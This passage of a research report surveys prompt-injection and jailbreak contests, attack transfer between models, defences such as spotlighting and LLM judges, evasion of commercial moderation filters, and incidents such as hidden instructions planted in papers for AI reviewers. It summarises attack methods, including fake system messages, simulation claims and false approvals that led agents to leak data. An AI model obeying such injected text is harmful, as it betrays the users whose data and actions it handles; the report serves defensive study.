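| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time in three of ten scenarios and never in the other seven. Its average failure rate is 3%, so the formula gives about a 95% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed. But the attacker will almost certainly succeed in the three weak scenarios and never in the others, so the average chance of success across the ten scenarios is about 30%.

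Repeated attempts still help attackers. An attacker was about 13 times as likely to succeed at least once in a hundred attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 as in a single attempt, and attackers can also learn from failures. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants neither ran out of ideas nor found a method that worked nearly every time.

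The measured success rate depends on the choice of attacks as much as on their number. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeed in 0.5% of attempts in the contest and 4.7% on the benchmark of strong attacks. The contest figure includes every failed attempt by participants of all abilities, while the benchmark starts with attacks that are already good.

### Do attacks on one model work on others?

Attacks on chat models and agents often transfer from one model to another, as adversarial examples for classifiers do. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou estimates that 15% to 50% of the attacks from the 2025 agent contest also worked on other models.

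How well an attack transfers to other models depends on which model it first worked on. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded on Opus. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another during the contest, which may have raised these figures.

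An attacker can download an open model and practise on it privately and cheaply, without risking a blocked account. The Qwen result suggests that such practice helps little against the most robust systems, although it might be enough against weaker commercial ones.

Some attacks also work across many tasks with only minor changes. In the most widespread type in the arena, the attacker told the agent that it was in a simulation with its own controls. Versions of this attack succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Other common methods included false system messages, made-up reasoning that the model might mistake for its own, and promises of rewards.

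Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest, run by the cloud company and the University of California, Berkeley, in which the same attack worked on agents with different jobs. A false claim that a manager had given approval could get an expense payment through in one scenario and inflate an order for industrial supplies in another. A company that tests its customer-service agent and its purchasing agent separately may therefore find the same weakness in both.

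### Do larger and newer models resist better?

A model's size alone does little to protect it from attack. In the 2025 agent contest, Gray Swan recorded an attack success rate of 6.49% against Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and 5.89% against Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found that GPT-4.5 was not correspondingly harder to attack than GPT-4o, though it is a much larger model.

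General ability predicts robustness slightly better, but not reliably. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates against 13 models with the models' scores on a test of graduate-level science. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be more robust, but with so few models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

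Differences between developers were more consistent. Attacks on each of the three Claude models in the arena succeeded at most 1.3% of the time, and the more capable Claude models resisted them better. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's resistance depends more on how its developer trains it than on how capable it is.

A company's newer models often resist attacks better than its older ones, but not always. The collection of 2,679 attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison favors Gemini 3 Pro, because it was not in the contest and nobody had tailored an attack to it. On the test that Schneier on Security describes, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI's figure barely changed, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

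It is also unclear whether reasoning before answering helps models resist attacks. In the 2025 agent contest, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini. In the later transfer test, attacks worked on 30% of tries against the reasoning version of Kimi K2 and 35% against the non-reasoning version. Most models in the arena had reasoning switched off, so its results may not reflect how the models behave in normal use.

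### Which defences held longest?

LLMail-Inject gives the best comparison, because teams attacked the same assistant behind different defences:

- A text classifier looks for signs of an injection in the email.
- Spotlighting marks the emails as data and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them.
- TaskTracker looks for changes inside the model that suggest it has switched to another task after reading an email.
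- An LLM judge is a second language model that decides whether an email contains an attack.

The second column covers the task of stealing a profit forecast from GPT-4o-mini. The third covers the whole first phase and counts only teams that succeeded in the end:

| Defence | Teams that broke it | Average attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – |
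| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of these | 17% | – |

The number of attempts varied widely between teams. For the LLM judge, the standard deviation was almost twice the average, so some teams got past it quickly and others needed thousands of attempts. The average also excludes teams that gave up, so it understates how hard the task was.

For the second phase, the organisers updated several defences, removed special formatting from the emails and blocked attacks that resembled earlier ones. Nobody then got past the full set of defences when it protected GPT-4o-mini. This is the best result for any defence in these contests, but the second phase was shorter and had fewer new participants. The organisers also changed so much at once that they can't tell which measure helped most.

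Combining detectors does not stop every attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues later tested combinations on about 25,000 first-phase emails that had made the assistant send a message. The best combination caught 99.8%, which would still let about 50 through. Combining detectors can also block more legitimate mail. The organisers tuned each classifier to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails, but if three classifiers each flagged a different 5%, users would lose 15% of their legitimate mail. An LLM judge is also much more expensive to run than a simple classifier.

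A static test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had failed less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks. The LLMail-Inject attacks worked on it 32% of the time, although nobody had written them for that model. GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time on the earlier agent tests, but it failed 23% of the time here.

These replays had no separate detectors, and GPT-5 is no longer a current model. Abdelnabi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the methods people had used. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 did not revise the attacks that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

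Limiting what a system can do prevents some attacks. Schulhoff and colleagues point out that an application that only needs to sort texts can return the label and nothing else. An attacker might still cause a wrong label but can't make the program print something offensive. For agents, Dziemian and colleagues recommend restricting their powers and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. An email assistant that must ask before sending anything is less convenient, but an injection alone can't make it leak a forecast.

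### A standing benchmark for jailbreaks

Each contest uses new tasks and attracts different people, so its results are hard to compare with the next one's. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is working on a fixed measure. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a test that builds on AILuminate, its existing safety benchmark. AILuminate checks how a model responds to potentially harmful requests in plain form. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark then applies publicly known attacks and compares the results:

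*resilience gap = ordinary safety − safety under attack*

MLCommons reports that none of 39 models did as well under attack as on the ordinary test. Some attacks used only text, and others combined text with images.

An unsafe model can have a small gap between its safety scores on ordinary and disguised requests. Suppose one model responds safely to 95% of ordinary requests and 80% of disguised ones, while another responds safely to 70% of ordinary requests and 65% of disguised ones. The second has the smaller gap, 5 points against 15, but is less safe on both kinds of request. A buyer should look at the score on disguised requests as well as the gap.

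Buyers can't yet do that for a particular product. MLCommons' results page for text, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, leaves out the models' names, and the benchmark is still a draft. Publicly known attacks are also a mild test because developers can prepare for them, whereas contest participants look for new ones.

Cisco, which sells security products for AI, criticises AILuminate and similar benchmarks for testing only one message at a time. In its own tests of 15 models, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% over a longer conversation. The rate rose from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro but fell by 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite, so a single-message test can understate or overstate a model's vulnerability.

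### How do current models stand?

Models have become much harder to attack since Gray Swan opened its contest platform in September 2024. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, recalled that attackers in that first contest jailbroke some open models from Chinese companies within minutes, Kahn reports. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic often took many hours, he said, but skilled attackers could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

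By July 2026, the differences between leading models were large. On the test that Schneier on Security describes, these were the chances that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

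A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed (3.1%) than fifteen attempts on Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Sol. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that by the company's October figures, the model resists 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect injections, which hide instructions in outside material, were therefore hundreds of times as likely to succeed. They were also the bigger problem in the 2025 agent contest. The two GPT figures come from different tests, so they don't show how much OpenAI's models improved.

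Resistance to injection and to jailbreaks can differ within the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol was well behind Claude on injections but among the strongest models against jailbreaks. The research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack, with no general jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, and $24 was enough for Grok in its weakest area.

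FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found belongs to a known type of attack that already has a defence. Much of the difference between these models may therefore come from how many of the available defences each company uses.

### Do prizes and unlimited attempts exaggerate the risk?

Contest conditions favour the attacker. Participants compete for money and face little or no penalty for failed attempts. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, they could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action the agent had to take. A criminal who sends a hostile email usually has neither piece of information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for attacks that have only one turn to work, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks.

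But a determined attacker also has many attempts. Someone who wants to target users of a popular assistant can open an account, recreate a typical situation and practise in private, then send only the version that worked. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models and found that they worked at least half the time. A targeted user might therefore face a risk closer to 50% than to the contest's 0.5%, if the real situation is similar enough to the one the attacker practised on.

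Contests can also underestimate the risk. Kahn reports Fredrikson as saying that attacks on agents now require so much technical skill that fewer people are able and willing to try. Four of the arena's five most widely usable groups of attacks each came entirely from a single person. If a few such people had stayed away, the models would have looked safer than they were. A government or criminal group could also spend far more on attacks than the arena's $40,000 in prizes.

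A given attack success rate matters more when more people use the system. If an assistant has 100,000 users who each receive 100 emails a day, and one email in 10,000 is hostile, the assistant will process 1,000 attacks a day. If 0.5% of attacks work, five will succeed each day. Each user then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being affected on a given day, which many would accept, but the company that runs the assistant has to deal with about 1,800 successful attacks a year.

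## Do these weaknesses appear in systems people use?

Altered text also gets past commercial services, with success rates from almost zero to nearly 100%, depending on the service and how the text was altered. Contest results are a poor guide to these rates because contests differ from live services in several ways, some of which make the danger look greater than it is and others smaller.

### How live services differ from contest targets

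Organisers often train the small systems that entrants attack themselves, such as the BERT classifiers in InCrediblAE. Large companies can afford bigger models and more training data, so contest results probably overstate how easily company filters fail. One exception is AutoMod, a filter for live chat on the streaming site Twitch. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) found that it recognised a smaller share of hateful comments than research classifiers built on GPT-2.

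Contests also allow more attempts than systems in use, and the strongest attacks in InCrediblAE needed hundreds or thousands of queries per text. If a website allows 100 posts a day, 1,000 attempts take ten days. But many sites get their filter from a supplier, and an attacker can often use the same filter directly. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists limits of 1 to 25 queries a second for five such services, two of them free. At one query a second, 1,000 attempts take 17 minutes, so a site's limit on posts offers little protection when attackers can query the filter directly.

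Live services change over time, which can make an old attack useless, though this may happen slowly. Hartmann and colleagues ran two of their experiments in spring 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them that summer.

Unlike a contest, a platform can also look at who is posting. Twitch repeatedly banned the automated accounts that Shukla and colleagues used, although the accounts kept to its message limits, and the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts. AutoMod itself seemed to judge each message separately. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful comments whether the researchers sent only these comments or mixed them with 100 harmless ones.

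Human reviewers can catch posts that software misses, but only if those posts are sent to them. Hartmann and colleagues describe systems that send people only the posts whose scores are close to the threshold. Suppose a site removes everything that scores above 0.8 and has people check posts between 0.5 and 0.8. An altered post that scores 0.6 reaches a reviewer, while one that scores 0.2 is published without review. Many contest attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so a reviewer would probably see some of the texts that counted as successes.

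Other differences make contests understate the danger. Contest attackers have to disguise hundreds of texts that the organisers chose, and their score is an average across all of them. Real attackers can drop the difficult texts and reuse whatever works, and a single post may be enough if it spreads widely. As Chai and colleagues point out, real attackers also don't need to disguise anything the filter already misses.

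Finally, an attack is less useful than its success rate suggests if readers ignore odd-looking messages. Przybyła and colleagues did not measure whether readers do so in InCrediblAE. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fan communities for romance games, offers some evidence from the Chinese social network Weibo. Nearly 40% of the abusive passages there were disguised, and posts containing them drew an average of 27 comments, compared with 8 for openly abusive posts. The disguise may not have caused the difference, and many commenters may have been arguing with the person who posted. Most of the disguises were slang or memes that fans would recognise. Only 5% of the abusive passages used words that sound alike or characters that look alike, so the study provides little evidence about how readers respond to odd spelling.

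### What commercial services miss without any disguise

To measure what an attack adds, researchers need to know how much harmful text a service misses anyway. Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial services in 2024. These are some of their results:

| Service | Hateful online comments missed | Harmless online comments flagged | Coded hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 52% |
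| Google Natural Language | 2% | 58% | 36% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26% | 17% | 33% or 54% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28% | 20% | 64% |
| Perspective (Google) | 21% | 3% | 75% |

The coded messages insult a group without using slurs, and a language model wrote many of them. Hartmann and colleagues report a figure of 33% for OpenAI on these messages, but the accuracy they report implies about 54%. Google Natural Language missed few hateful comments mainly because it flagged so many comments, including more than half of the harmless ones.

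Shukla and colleagues sent more than 107,000 comments from four research collections to AutoMod, Twitch's moderation tool. At its strictest setting, it flagged only 22% of the hateful ones. One collection, DynaHate, contains examples written to fool hate-speech classifiers. AutoMod flagged 41% of the hateful comments in DynaHate and 41% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than chance there.

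The main reason seems to be that AutoMod looks for slurs. When the researchers added slurs to 110 hateful comments that it had missed, it caught every one. People can therefore often post hateful messages on Twitch by avoiding slurs. AutoMod also flagged at least 89.5% of harmless statements that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people.

### Tests with altered text

The best-known early test of a live service was on Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity. In 2017, Hossein Hosseini and colleagues found that misspelling an insult could lower the score, which lets abuse through. They also found that adding "not" in front of an insult left the score high, which causes false alarms about comments such as "You are not an idiot".

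Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, retested the second weakness on two sets of 418 and 382 sentences and report that Perspective still had it. They used Perspective's own scores to help decide where to add "not", so the sentences were probably harder for it than ordinary ones. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) tested changes to letters and spaces and found that Perspective sometimes returned no score for heavily altered text. Such comments would get through on a site that publishes whatever its filter can't score instead of holding it for review.

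Small changes also got offensive text past AutoMod, Twitch's moderation tool. Shukla and colleagues took 50 offensive fragments that AutoMod caught in their original form and altered each in six ways, such as adding spaces or changing the spelling. After some of these changes, AutoMod caught only 4% of the fragments. It still recognised certain common slurs after every change but one, perhaps because Twitch had prepared for the disguises people use most.

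*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of systems with 249 short harmful texts. It uses three standard attack programs, including DeepWordBug, one of the older attacks in InCrediblAE. It also introduces an attack that places a harmful message inside a harmless text, such as a hotel review, and uses layout and emphasis to make the message stand out to a human reader.

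The table shows the share of harmful text that six of the 13 systems missed. The ranges in the second and fourth columns cover five categories of harm, and those in the third cover the three standard attacks:

| System | Unaltered | Standard attacks | Layout attack, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 11–39% | 33–34% | 83–88% |
| Perspective | 6–38% | 32–33% | 94–99% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 3–22% | 17–18% | 95–100% |
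| OpenAI Moderation | 3–22% | 19% | 97–100% |
| GPT-4o | 0–11% | 8–10% | 96–98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0–8% | 5–8% | 88–93% |

Most of the moderate success that Yang and colleagues report for the standard attacks comes from texts the services would have missed anyway. The published percentages imply that Amazon's service missed between 30 and 44 of the 249 unaltered texts. After the standard attacks it missed 42 to 45, so each attack got at most 15 more texts past it. In InCrediblAE, DeepWordBug alone changed 53% of BERT's decisions about false claims. The two tests measure different things, but the contrast suggests that an attack's success against a small research model is a poor predictor of its success against commercial services.

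The layout attack shows that the same services can fail almost completely against an unfamiliar disguise. In a survey of 250 people, 92% still recognised the harmful message in the layout used for the table. Respondents knew that the survey was about harmful content, so people scrolling through a website might notice the message less often. Some sites, such as Reddit, don't offer the highlighting used in the attack. When Yang and colleagues left it out, the attack still worked nearly every time against some systems if the attacker had three attempts.

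### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research manuscripts from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable review. The instructions were in white text or tiny letters, which people would overlook but a language model would read. Such instructions are a form of indirect prompt injection.

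One author defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. But an instruction to praise the paper also benefits its author, and asking the model to include an unusual word would expose those reviewers just as well.

The International Conference on Machine Learning declared that hiding instructions in a paper to get a good review is misconduct, even if the reviewer was not supposed to use AI. It found a handful of cases among the papers it had accepted for 2025 and reported the authors to its ethics officials, but it did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away. At the time, the publisher Springer Nature allowed AI in parts of the review process, while Elsevier did not let reviewers use it. The reports show that authors tried to influence AI reviewers, but they don't show that the attempts worked.

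In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. A single hostile email could make Copilot leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness and said it knew of no affected customers. The attack closely resembled the task in the LLMail-Inject contest, which had ended two months earlier.

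### Do defences survive attackers who adapt?

A defence that blocks every known attack may still fail once attackers know how it works and design new attacks for it. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and defeated most of them with attacks adapted to each defence. Many of the defeated defences had originally appeared to stop nearly all attacks.

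Adversarial training has a similar problem. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that rank search results or rate a chat model's answers. They found that training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. Combining several kinds of training protected against more of the known attacks and also improved the models' ordinary results, but it can't guarantee protection against a new attack.

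Tamber and colleagues let their attack programs try up to 256 versions of a text at each of up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 in all. A smaller search could have made the models look much more robust than they were. Few people could send that many queries to a live website, but someone with a copy of the model could run the search privately.

A company that sees an attack that uses a new disguise can add it to the training data or block it directly, whereas a contest system usually stays the same until the event ends. It then matters how much harm the attack does before the company notices, which a contest with a single deadline can't measure.

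### Have the contests changed practice?

Some companies now enter the contests or help pay for them. Pangram, which sells software that detects AI-written text, entered the 2025 RAID contest. Several AI developers helped pay for the prizes in Gray Swan's latest contest on agents.

It is harder to find a defence that a company adopted because of a contest. Microsoft, which helped run LLMail-Inject, wrote in July 2025 that it protects its own products with spotlighting, a method that marks outside text as data. But its researchers had published the method before the contest began. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, advises against leaving moderation decisions entirely to software. InCrediblAE's results support that advice, though Google had warned about errors in Perspective years earlier.

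Regulation may have a greater effect. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must guard against, but it requires specific measures against them only "where appropriate" and sets no maximum attack success rate.

The European Commission's *AI Act* covers only some of the systems in these contests. It lists software that marks exams or sorts job applications as high-risk, but an ordinary social media filter would not normally qualify, however easily people can evade it.

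These duties do not apply yet. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them less than a week before many were due to start. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Developers who follow the finished standards will be legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, so the standards could largely determine how thoroughly companies test. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in the robustness rules and hope to inform both the standards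 and the benchmarks that the Act requires the Commission to encourage.

The Act is stricter about the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 explicitly requires their developers to conduct and document adversarial testing. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.
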